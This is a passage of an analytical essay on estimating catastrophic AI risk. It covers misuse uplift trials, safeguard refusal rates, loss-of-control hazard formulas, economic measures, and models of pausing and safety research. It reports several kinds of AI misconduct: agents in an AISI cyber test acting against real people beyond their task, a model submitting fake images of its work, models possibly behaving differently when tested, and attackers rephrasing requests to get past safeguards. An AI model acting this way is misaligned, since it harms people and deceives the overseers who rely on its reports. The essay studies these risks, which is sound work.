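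One of the trial's organizers, writing for METR (2026), defends using written tests alongside trials. When models did worse than experts on those tests, a low score was good evidence that they posed little risk. Now that models beat most experts, a high score doesn't establish how much risk they pose in practice, and trials are needed to find out. But a team of four spent more than a year on the trial, which cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models launched while it was running. The organizer therefore proposes trials about every six months, with written tests for each model in between. The trial may also have understated what AI can do, because novices were still learning how to use it. About 40 percent never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped them find mistakes.

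### Which people, and compared with what?

The trial leaves out experts, whom AI might help more. The misuse formula treats all actors as alike, but an analyst can calculate a hazard rate for each group and add them up. In an invented example, 1,000 novices each have a 0.001 percent chance of success per attempt and 10 experts each have a 1 percent chance. If everyone makes one attempt a year and defences fail one time in ten, the novices contribute 0.001 to the yearly hazard rate and the experts 0.01. Multiplying each group's chance of success by 1.4 adds 0.0004 for the novices and 0.004 for the experts. A study of novices alone can therefore miss most of the increase, though novices would account for most of it if there were enough of them. METR's organizer says trials with experts are essential and will be much harder to run.

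The result of an evaluation also depends on the comparison group. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some used a model from the start, some used only public tools such as a search engine, and some revised their first plan with a model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. Plans written with a model sometimes reached expert quality as instructions, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological domain. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions without adding much to the hazard if people could have found similar help elsewhere.

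Developers sometimes instead compare a new model with one that is already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a biological plan with either the new Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial had no laboratory stage, so the report treats it as only one piece of evidence. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to judge what one release adds, but it can hide a gradual build-up. If each of five successive models raised the chance of success by 10 percent over the last, each comparison would show only a small increase, but the total increase would be 61 percent. Estimates of cumulative hazard therefore need a fixed baseline.

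### What incidents add

Evaluations measure some of the factors in the misuse formula, while incidents reflect all of them, including safeguards and defences. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported that cyberattacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the rate rose at least eightfold.

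The Japanese figure counts breaches of all kinds. AI may have played a part in many of them, but the total doesn't show how many, and changes in reporting can also move it. A total also doesn't show which factor changed, since an eightfold rise could come from each actor making eight times as many attempts, or from the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the success rate each doubling.

The NCSC's description suggests that the rise in incidents came from more attempts. It said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. If a catastrophe would require breaking into well-defended systems, its hazard has probably risen less than the number of incidents has.

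Small harms predict large ones best when both come from the same process and differ mainly in size. Suppose that 1,000 attacks a year each cause at least $1 million of damage, and that the share causing more than some larger amount D is

share = (D / $1 million)^(−a)

The exponent a determines how quickly attacks become rarer as damage increases. With a = 1, one attack in 10,000 causes more than $10 billion of damage, which happens on average once in ten years. With a = 1.5, the share is one in a million, and the average wait is a thousand years. Data on thousands of small incidents might not be enough to distinguish between these two values, because estimating the exponent well also requires data on large incidents.

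If a stays fixed, an eightfold rise in small attacks means an eightfold rise in large ones. But AI could also change a. Many more attempts by unskilled attackers would add mostly small incidents and make large ones a smaller share of the total. An agent that can attack thousands of targets at once could increase that share. Lowering a from 1.5 to 1.25 would make attacks above $10 billion ten times as frequent, even if the total number of incidents stayed the same.

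There are even fewer biological attacks to count. Even if the hazard was constant, ten years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year at 95 percent confidence. Analysts have to depend on evaluations and judgement for such harms. Cybercrime incident counts are a useful check on whether a measured rise in AI ability is reaching real attackers, but a poor basis for estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

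### Effort and safeguards

The result of an evaluation depends on how hard the testers try. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier version. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on such networks and thinks they would probably do better with more. Evaluators therefore treat a result as a lower limit on what a model can do. A failed test is weak evidence that the chance of success in the misuse formula is low, unless the testers worked about as hard as a determined attacker would.

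Testing without safeguards pushes the estimate in the other direction. It is the right way to find out what a thief could do with a stolen model, or what anyone could do with an openly published model of the same ability. For a model that customers can use only through its developer, the analyst also needs to know how often the safeguards work. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

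The share of requests that get through has therefore fallen from 41 to 8.5 percent, a factor of 4.8. If attackers could try each request only once, this drop would outweigh the 2.3-fold rise in success on Irregular's hard challenges, but not the change on Zero Energy, where success rose from zero to every completed run. But attackers can rephrase and try again. At 8.5 percent per try, someone making 20 independent tries would have an 83 percent chance of getting through at least once. Monitoring accounts can stop an attacker partway through such a series, which is why OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

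### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In misuse a person decides to attack, but in a loss of control the model itself starts the harmful act. The hazard then depends on the model's tendencies as well as its abilities:

hazard rate = agent runs per year × chance of a harmful attempt per run × chance of success × chance that controls fail

Suppose a model is run 100 million times a year and one run in 100 million leads to a serious attempt to escape human control. If 10 percent of such attempts would succeed against passive defences and the remaining controls fail 1 percent of the time, the hazard rate is 0.001 a year. A later model might succeed half the time but make an attempt in only one run in a billion. Its hazard rate would be 0.0005 a year, half as high, although it would succeed five times as often in a capability test.

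Evaluations of ability sometimes reveal tendencies by accident. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then paused its highest-risk tests, tightened limits on the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. The incident shows that agents can overstep a task in ways their operators did not intend, but it does not give a rate for the far more serious behaviour in the formula.

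Such a rate is very hard to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one run in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without seeing it. For one in 100 million, they would need 300 million runs, and the result would still be misleading if the model behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested. Records of ordinary use can cover far more runs, but they help only if monitors detect the behaviour.

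Ability is easier to test than tendencies, and a model that can't get past the controls is not dangerous in this way even if it tries in every run. That argument worked for models that failed the tests, but for a model that succeeds in every completed run, the hazard estimate has to be based on its tendencies, the controls around it and the number of copies running.

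## Economic output and deployment

The number of copies running depends on deployment, one of four economic quantities that people often conflate when discussing AI progress. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of total output. AI companies' revenue is what customers pay for AI. The share of paid work that AI can do is an ability, whether or not anyone uses it. Deployment is how much AI people and companies run, and what they allow it to do.

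*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts US GDP growth at about 2 percent a year over the past 150 years. Lewis describes AI companies' revenue and investment as growing roughly exponentially, which would be true at 20 percent a year or at 300 percent, and adds that any effect on employment is still hard to detect. Deployment has no single growth rate because it could be measured in users, hours or tasks. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hours worked by interactive AI agents at that AI company grew rapidly relative to employees' hours, reaching a ratio of six to one by August 2026.

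### The Remote Labor Index

The share of paid work that AI can do is better documented. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real projects by freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The Chinese technology report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) describes the design. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score is the percentage of projects for which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

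The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent by July 2026, and Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, while GDP growing at its usual pace would have risen about 2 percent.

The sixteenfold increase is so large partly because the score started near zero. Over the same period, the share of projects that the best agent failed fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent, a drop of two fifths. The score cannot exceed 100 percent, so it can rise less than 2.5-fold from here. In Anthropic's own table, two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, score about 21 percent, roughly half the top score.

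Better workflows and bigger budgets also contributed. In the July test, a second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project and other models up to $50. The projects sold for about $600 on average, so even the higher limit was well below what a client would pay a person.

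The index also gives reason to doubt that time horizons can predict economic effects. Programming tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern does not hold across the index's wider range of work. A model with a one-week time horizon in software may fail a two-hour job in another field.

### From ability to output

Ability can rise sixteenfold with hardly any effect on GDP. Suppose that work of the kind in the index makes up 5 percent of an economy, that AI can do 41.3 percent of it, that clients give AI a quarter of the work it can do, and that this halves the cost of that work. The saving is 0.05 × 0.413 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.26 percent of output. At the 2025 score of 2.5 percent, it would have been 0.016 percent. These shares are invented, but any realistic ones would also shrink the effect, because each step between ability and output multiplies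 the gain by a fraction.

Benchmarks can also overstate how much useful work AI can do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that designers often build benchmarks to compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. On tasks from Epoch AI's work, such as graphic design and planning research, the best models averaged 65 percent of the available marks. An employer may get little value from such work if a person has to find and fix its faults.

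People can still be paid for jobs that AI can do. Upwork, the marketplace that supplied the index's projects, collaborated on OpenAI's November 2026 study, *Work at the Frontier*. The study found that demand for freelancers was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

### Why richer societies might be safer

Output lags so far behind ability that it may seem an odd choice of progress variable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a reason for it, which is that wealth pays for safety. In the part of their model that includes policy, A is the highest consumption that technology makes feasible, and people actually consume a fraction x of it. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection such as pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing things. The hazard rate is

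δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant, α measures how quickly technology adds danger and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β exceeds both α and 1. With α = 1 and β = 2, a society that doubles its technology and keeps its consumption unchanged has to halve x. The hazard rate is then 2 × (1/2)², or half of what it was.

The planner in this model chooses x by weighing consumption now against the chance of losing the future. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner gives up none of it and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose. Past some level of wealth, the planner starts to cut x, and the hazard rate eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern some economists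 see in pollution as countries get richer.

The hazard rate falls fast enough to leave a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, which describes how quickly people tire of extra consumption, is greater than 1. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. The value of the future then levels off while the benefit of consuming a little more keeps shrinking, so the planner accepts less and less risk. At γ = 1, the hazard rate still falls, but too slowly to keep cumulative hazard finite. Below 1, it settles at a constant level above zero.

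Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example sets γ at 1.5, technology growth at 2 percent a year and today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rate rises for roughly another 25 years, peaks below 0.2 percent, and then declines. In the long run, people give up so much consumption for safety that it grows by only 0.8 percent a year, while the hazard rate falls by 0.4 percent a year. The chance of long-run survival from today is about 65 percent.

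The ten-year leap forward described earlier raises that 65 percent chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If nobody ever gave up consumption for safety, the hazard rate in this example would grow by 2 percent a year forever and survival would be impossible, so the entire 65 percent depends on policy. The extra 0.7 points come from skipping ten years of exposure to the hazard, but that gain would also be zero if the richer future society failed to buy the safety the model assumes.

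The curve also makes output an awkward measure of danger, because the same change in output can raise or lower the hazard rate. On these parameter values, a temporary 10 percent rise in technology raises the hazard rate by 10 percent before the planner starts making sacrifices and lowers it by about 2 percent afterwards. Measured GDP is not quite the right quantity either. If a government bans a dangerous production process, the forgone output still counts toward A, because it was feasible, but not toward GDP.

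### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, an earlier version of this theory, probably the best argument that the present danger is temporary, but rejects it. In the model, the hazard rate rises with consumption and falls with the output of a separate safety sector. Linking hazard to consumption suits climate change, where burning fuel to produce goods does the damage. But the people most worried about extinction mainly fear uncontrolled AI and engineered diseases, and those dangers grow with technology even if consumption doesn't.

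Replacing consumption with technology in the 2020 formula could change the model's results, because technology is an input to both sectors. Thorstad also doubts that money and labour can always provide safety. Protecting Earth from a large asteroid would require technology to deflect it, but someone could use the same technology to steer an asteroid toward Earth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their newer model withstands the criticism. In the formula above, danger does come directly from technology, through A^α, so they have answered the main objection. The doubt about asteroids remains as a doubt that β exceeds α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if it does not, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. They defend the assumption on the grounds that without it the rate of growth would make no difference, which is a reason to set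 the case aside but not evidence that β exceeds α.

Thorstad also objects that real societies do not choose the best policy. Safety is a global public good, so each country has only a weak incentive to pay for it, as Leigh describes. Suppose the world consists of twenty equal countries, each counting only its own share of the harm. In the newer model, with the worked example's parameter values and the value of the future unchanged, these countries would begin to make sacrifices about a century later than a single planner would. By then the hazard rate would be about seven times as high as at the planner's turning point.

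Thorstad mentions only in a footnote that advanced AI might end the danger by bringing the other risks under control. A reader commenting on *Summary*, the précis by Harris (2023), complained that this is the main reason most people think the danger is temporary. If that reader is right, the eventual fall in hazard depends on how capable AI is and whether people can trust it, so national wealth alone would be the wrong measure for predicting when hazard will fall.

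### When danger grows faster than income

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the technology level A both creates the hazard and provides the resources for protection, so the two are always linked. AI could make them grow at different rates. Suppose the worked example, with β = 2, is changed so that the unprotected hazard, meaning the hazard rate if society gave up nothing for safety, grows at its own rate. People can then hold consumption steady and still become safer only if the unprotected hazard grows more slowly than the square of feasible consumption. If feasible consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the limit on the unprotected hazard's growth is about 4 percent a year. If AI raised the growth of feasible consumption to 10 percent, the limit would be 21 percent.

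Nobody knows how fast the unprotected hazard of AI is growing, but 4 percent a year is tiny compared with tenfold growth in the time horizon. If the unprotected hazard doubled every year while feasible consumption grew by 2 percent, the actual hazard rate would rise by about 14 percent a year even under the best policy, so the Kuznets curve would never turn down. People would also be cutting their consumption by 23 percent a year, which no government could ask of them for long.

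Institutions may also add a delay. If a law takes three years to pass and the danger doubles every year, the danger will be eight times greater by the time the law passes than when work on it began. If the danger grows by 2 percent a year, it will be only about 6 percent greater after the same delay.

Rich societies have a mixed record of spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even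 if future generations are given no weight. He also concludes that actual spending is very likely too low.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or just over a cent per person. They consider this a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work on smaller disasters that also protects against large ones. Even so, the pandemic gives little reason to expect the right response to AI. People could see the deaths and changed their behaviour within weeks, but they would have nothing to react to if a catastrophe came without smaller ones first.

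### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones's 2023 paper takes the danger of AI as fixed and uses the gains from economic growth to determine how much of it people should accept. Suppose that running an advanced AI for another year makes everyone 10 percent richer from then on and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption, so the expected loss is 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, which makes another year worth the risk. As people get richer, they value a year of life at a higher multiple of consumption, and they should stop running the AI once that multiple reaches ten. If the annual risk were 2 percent, the expected loss would already be 12 percent at the outset, so they should never start running it.

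If γ = 1, people would run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ = 2, they would stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent risk of extinction and a 57 percent rise in consumption.

Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking for a permanent change in the economy. The alternative to taking the risk is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and a life expectancy of 100 years.

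| γ | Growth of 10 percent a year | Growth of 10 percent and life expectancy of 200 years | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is in years of life. A forecast of GDP alone would miss most of the benefit of longer lives.

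The gain from AI is the growth beyond what people would have had without it. A forum essay that extends the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds 2 percent growth in the years without AI. In one of its cases, this cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

The gap between AI's abilities and its effect on output therefore makes Jones's rule stricter. If AI added 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth instead of 10, and a year of life were valued at six years' consumption, the highest acceptable risk would be 0.05 percent a year. If AI becomes dangerous before it makes people much richer, they bear the risk without the gains that were supposed to justify it.

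### Money as a unit

The strongest argument for economic measures is that they record what people do with AI. In the formula for loss of control, the hazard rate is proportional to the number of agent runs per year, so an excellent model that nobody runs adds nothing to it. A measure of deployment can therefore enter the formula directly, without a curve to convert test scores into danger.

Widespread use can also weaken the controls. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they check less of the output themselves. A hospital or bank that has handed much of its work to AI also cannot switch it off in an emergency without stopping its own services. The more of an economy's output comes from AI, the more damage a shutdown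 would do, and the longer people may hesitate to order one.

Lewis doubts that any capability score has meaningful units and suggests that money may be the least bad alternative. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Economic outcomes are also easier to interpret, since anyone can see why doubled unemployment would matter but few people know whether to worry about an ECI score of 300. Lewis adds that most accounts of AI transforming the world involve drastic economic changes, so if productivity statistics show no change, the transformation may not have happened yet.

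Revenue also has weaknesses as a measure of hazard. The hazard comes from the runs, and revenue can understate how fast their number grows. If revenue doubles while the price of a run halves, the number of runs has quadrupled. Lewis notes that investors may be subsidizing some of the demand, in which case revenue does not reflect what the product is worth. Buyers can pay for quality only if they can recognize it. In one of the Remote Labor Index's 3D modelling projects, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its work, and a judge could detect this only by opening the model file and checking its geometry. A client who looked only at the images might have paid in full.

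### What economic measures miss

Economic output lags behind AI ability by an unknown and changing amount, which is the worst problem for hazard models. In Lewis's example from programming, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers went from a 20 percent loss of productivity with AI to something like a 20 percent gain, with many caveats. Lewis thinks that AI agents have nonetheless changed how programmers work, and suggests that the products and habits needed to exploit a model may arrive well after the model does. An attacker who has already learned to use the model would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to do so.

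Rare misuse hardly registers in economic statistics. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the UK's hardest simulated network at a median cost of $168 a run. A real attack at that price would add $168 to an AI company's revenue, the same as $168 of harmless use. The damage would show up in GDP only afterwards, if at all, so GDP could not help forecast the catastrophe.

Revenue figures also omit models that companies use only internally, however many agents run on them. To count those agents, outside statisticians would need the kind of internal data that Wilmers and colleagues had at Anthropic, and few companies publish such data.

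A policy can widen this gap. If a government banned the sale of new frontier models but didn't limit how developers use them, revenue would stop growing, and so would the hazard from customers who misuse the newest models. But developers could still use thousands of agents to build the next system, and the hazard of losing control of one would keep rising even as every economic measure made the ban look successful.

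## Models in which safety research and AI capability advance separately

Developers could also use those agents for safety research. Whether slower development reduces risk then depends on how quickly safety research advances relative to capabilities, and on what happens to that research during a delay. Gan's model treats safety research and capabilities as separate quantities, although most of the results quoted so far left safety research out.

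### The hazard formula with safety knowledge

The full formula in Gan is

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × (speed at which F rises)] × e^(−S)

F is the capability index from 0 to 1 described earlier. S is safety knowledge, which starts at 0 and reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard rate. In the main version of the model, knowledge never goes out of date, so what researchers learn from a weak system protects equally well against a much stronger one.

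A company that spends 5 percent of its compute on safety research adds 0.086 to S each month, which reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Half of this progress needs no dedicated compute, because developers learn by studying deployed systems. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Moving all of the company's compute to safety research, a 20-fold increase, therefore multiplies monthly progress by only 2.74.

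Several inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which offers them "for the sake of example" and stresses that both the speed of development and the difficulty of making AI safe are uncertain.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time from F = 0 to F = 1 at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
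| Probability if regulators cap each company's risk | About 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Leading companies | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Time a rival needs to catch up with a halted leader | About a year | AI Futures Project |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Speed of capability research at F = 1, for the same compute | 10 times that at F = 0 | Gan's assumption |
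| Division between state and step hazard | Half each | Gan's assumption |
| Share of hazard in the upper half of F | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Later hazard removed by a month of safety research | 8.3% | Fitted to the 40% figure |

Gan fits the last number by treating the regulators' cap as a one-year pause at F = 0, during which compute does not grow. The year of safety research reduces the later cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and the pause itself adds 0.018. The total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent probability.

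Gan credits the entire improvement to extra months of research. The AI Futures Project also expects a cap to make companies choose safer but more expensive designs, monitor their systems more closely and withdraw ones that misbehave. The fitted productivity may therefore be too high.

### What safety knowledge follows

Adding up the hazard by level of capability, as in the earlier integral, gives

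H = ∫ [h(F) / v(F) + k(F)] × e^(−S) dF

where v(F) is the speed of progress at level F.

Suppose that AI does the safety research and only a more capable AI can discover anything new. Then S depends only on capability, so each level of F has a fixed value of S. Slower progress increases h(F)/v(F) and changes nothing else, so it only adds state hazard.

If S instead grows by a fixed amount each month, a slower world reaches every level later and with more knowledge. Its state hazard lasts longer, but e^(−S) is smaller at each level, so its total hazard can be higher or lower than a faster world's.

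A simple case shows how much depends on this. Let capability rise steadily from 0 to 1 over T months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.5 for the whole crossing, both before any protection. If S rises steadily to a final value of q, then

H = (0.01T + 0.5) × (1 − e^(−q)) / q

Let q be 1 for a ten-month crossing. If knowledge grows with calendar time, q doubles when T doubles, but if it grows with capability, q stays at 1. The table gives the probability of catastrophe.

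| What safety knowledge follows | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 31.6% | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| Half calendar time, half capability | 31.6% | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| Capability | 31.6% | 35.8% | 43.4% |

The three rows give the same result for the ten-month crossing, so a complete record of it could not show which row was right. They differ on whether slowing down would help. Doubling the length of the crossing reduces the risk if more than about 38 percent of the knowledge comes with time.

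Delay does not guarantee a lower cumulative hazard, even when safety knowledge grows with calendar time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a counterexample with a constant state hazard and no step hazard. Delay also increases hazard in the case above if the step hazard is removed. Cumulative hazard then rises from 0.063 to 0.086 when the crossing takes 20 months instead of 10, because the later levels are no more dangerous than the first and the extra knowledge reduces hazard too little to offset the longer exposure.

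For a short pause after which development continues at its old pace, Gan compares two quantities:

hazard saved per month of pause = m × A − w

Here m is the knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the system in use. At the start of the scenario, the saving, mA − w, is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It shrinks as the system in use becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead, and it reaches zero at about month 15.9.

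In a mixed case, only the knowledge that accumulates while capability isn't advancing counts toward m. Under Gan's equations, a pause at the start reduces risk if this part makes up at least 2 percent of the fitted rate. The threshold rises to 17 percent for a pause at month 12 and 100 percent at month 15.9. So if AI's own progress drives nearly all safety research, only an early pause can be worthwhile.

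When S depends only on F, an analyst can multiply h(F) and k(F) by e^(−S) and drop S from the formula. Safety research that keeps pace with capability therefore affects the value of delay no more than having no safety research would. The earlier results for policies under which safety research achieves nothing, such as the 5.4-point increase in risk from minimum compute shares, also apply when safety research keeps pace with capability.

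### Results for racing companies and a common rule

Gan models three companies that each choose how much compute to devote to capability research. Each company bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and arriving early improves its chance of winning the market. It therefore delays another month only if doing so reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. A rule that binds all three companies and maximizes their joint payoff would require the delay for a reduction of as little as 0.0025.

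The racing companies put half of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put 0.06 percent of their compute into capability research, finish in 69 months and run a 5.8 percent risk. If the rule also required them to use a quarter of their compute for safety, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

Requiring more safety research without limiting speed achieves much less. With a quarter of compute going to safety, the racing companies raise their capability research to 75 percent of compute, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. Gan fixes the safety share in advance, but in practice companies choose it, and safety and speed compete for the same resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let companies make this choice and find that adding competitors shifts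 resources from safety to speed.

Gan varies many of the inputs:

| Scenario | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 5.8% |
| Full-speed risk of 25 percent | 25% | 3.8% |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 75% | 4% |
| Three quarters of the hazard is state hazard | 75% | 7.0% |
| Safety research is a quarter less productive | 89% | 7.4% |
| Safety research is twice as productive | 44% | 3.5% |
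| The rule may delay the end by at most 12 months | 75% | 47% |

All of these scenarios assume that safety knowledge grows with calendar time, so the similar results that the common rule gives in every row but the last are weak evidence that it is robust. By month 69, S has reached about 5.9, which divides the hazard by about 380. At full speed, S ends at 1.55, which divides the hazard by less than 5. If each level of capability came with the same safety knowledge as it does at full speed, Gan's equations would put the risk of the 69-month path at about 86 percent, so the choice between these two assumptions affects the risk far more than any of the variations in the table.

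Researchers also seem unlikely to keep removing 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard every month for almost six years while their AI systems barely improve. They would probably run out of problems to study on such systems, although they would likely learn something in that time.

### Safety research first

In another of Gan's policies, a company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then develops AI along its original path, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can match the original pace with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. It uses the rest for safety research, and customers get nothing until development ends in month 30.

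This policy leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe if the productivity of safety research equals its fitted value. The risk is 8 percent if productivity is 69 percent of that value, the lowest level at which the policy keeps the three companies' combined hazard below Gan's limit of 4.9 percent a month. Below 57 percent of the fitted value, no policy could stay under that limit without delaying development by more than a year.

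The policy depends on lessons from early systems still applying to later ones. If half of the knowledge became obsolete as F rose from 0 to 1, the policy would need 107 percent of the fitted productivity instead of 69 percent. If knowledge depended only on capability, the year of safety research would add none, and the risk would be about 76 percent.

The effects of other policies depend even more on how the safety technology is modelled. Gan tests ten versions of it, which vary how productive research is, how much knowledge lasts and whether danger continues after F reaches 1. Minimum compute shares reduce the probability of catastrophe in every version, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a cap on the monthly hazard ranges from a 74-point reduction in that probability to a 24-point increase. The cap can increase the probability because a company that learns slowly spends many more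 months near the cap.

If safety research is less productive, whether a hazard cap reduces risk can depend on what else the analyst holds fixed. Suppose research is half as productive as in Gan's fit. If the danger of unprotected AI stays the same, the risk from full-speed development rises to 93.5 percent, and the cap reduces it to 88.1 percent. If the analyst instead keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent, unprotected AI must be less dangerous than Gan assumed, and the same cap increases the risk to 81.6 percent. An analyst who revises the estimate of research productivity must therefore also revise either the estimate of total risk or the assumed danger of unprotected AI.

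The assumption that three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of F is also a choice of unit. Gan's choice gives the first system a state hazard of only 0.24 percent a month, so waiting at the start adds almost no risk. If three quarters of the hazard fell instead in the second half of the period's three compute doublings, the first system's state hazard would be about 1.1 percent a month. With equally productive safety research, a pause at the start would still reduce risk, but pauses would stop being worthwhile at month 13.6 instead of 15.9.

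### Does AI speed up both kinds of research?

The amount of safety knowledge available at each level of capability depends on the relative speeds of safety and capability research. If AI makes capability research *a* times as fast and safety research *b* times as fast, each unit of capability arrives with *b*/*a* times as much new safety knowledge. If both speed up equally, this ratio is 1 and the amount of safety knowledge at each level is unchanged. Gan's baseline is pessimistic on this point because it assumes that better AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end but does not speed up safety research.

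Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. Gan notes that this gives regulators a reason for optimism but no number to use. In addition, an increase in b improves the prospects only if a has grown by less.

One reason to expect b to lag behind is that AI improves fastest on tasks that a computer can check. Capability researchers can check their work with a benchmark score or a training loss, but it is harder to verify that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. In the METR test described earlier, models had to design new AI evaluations, a common task in safety research, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

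Because safety research is harder to check, AI could also do it badly without its developers noticing. As an invented example, suppose AI did all the safety research in Gan's scenario and a hidden fault reduced its output by a third. S would end at 1.03 instead of 1.55, and the final hazard rate would be about 68 percent higher. A company that judged its progress by counting finished projects could overestimate S.

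Even if AI does most of the safety research, safety knowledge (S) may still grow during a pause, because existing systems can keep working. S depends on capability alone only if each generation of AI quickly discovers everything it can, so that further progress requires a better one. It is more plausible that stronger systems learn faster and that every system eventually reaches diminishing returns. Developers could test this by using the same unchanged model for safety research for several months and recording whether it kept producing useful results.

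This affects when a pause would be most valuable. The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI can help with the research. In Gan's main scenario, a year-long pause works best at the start, when it reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent. The start is still the best time if the productivity of safety research triples as capability rises. If half of the safety knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best time to begin is month 9.2, but waiting until then reduces the risk only from 30 to 27 percent compared with beginning at once.

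If safety research became ten times as productive, matching the assumed gain in capability research, and no knowledge became obsolete, the best time to start a pause would be between months 5 and 6 by Gan's equations. The risk would be about 13 percent, compared with 15 percent if the pause came at the start. At least in this scenario, the disagreement over timing therefore matters less than it seems, and much less than whether research continues during the pause.

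### Timing a single launch

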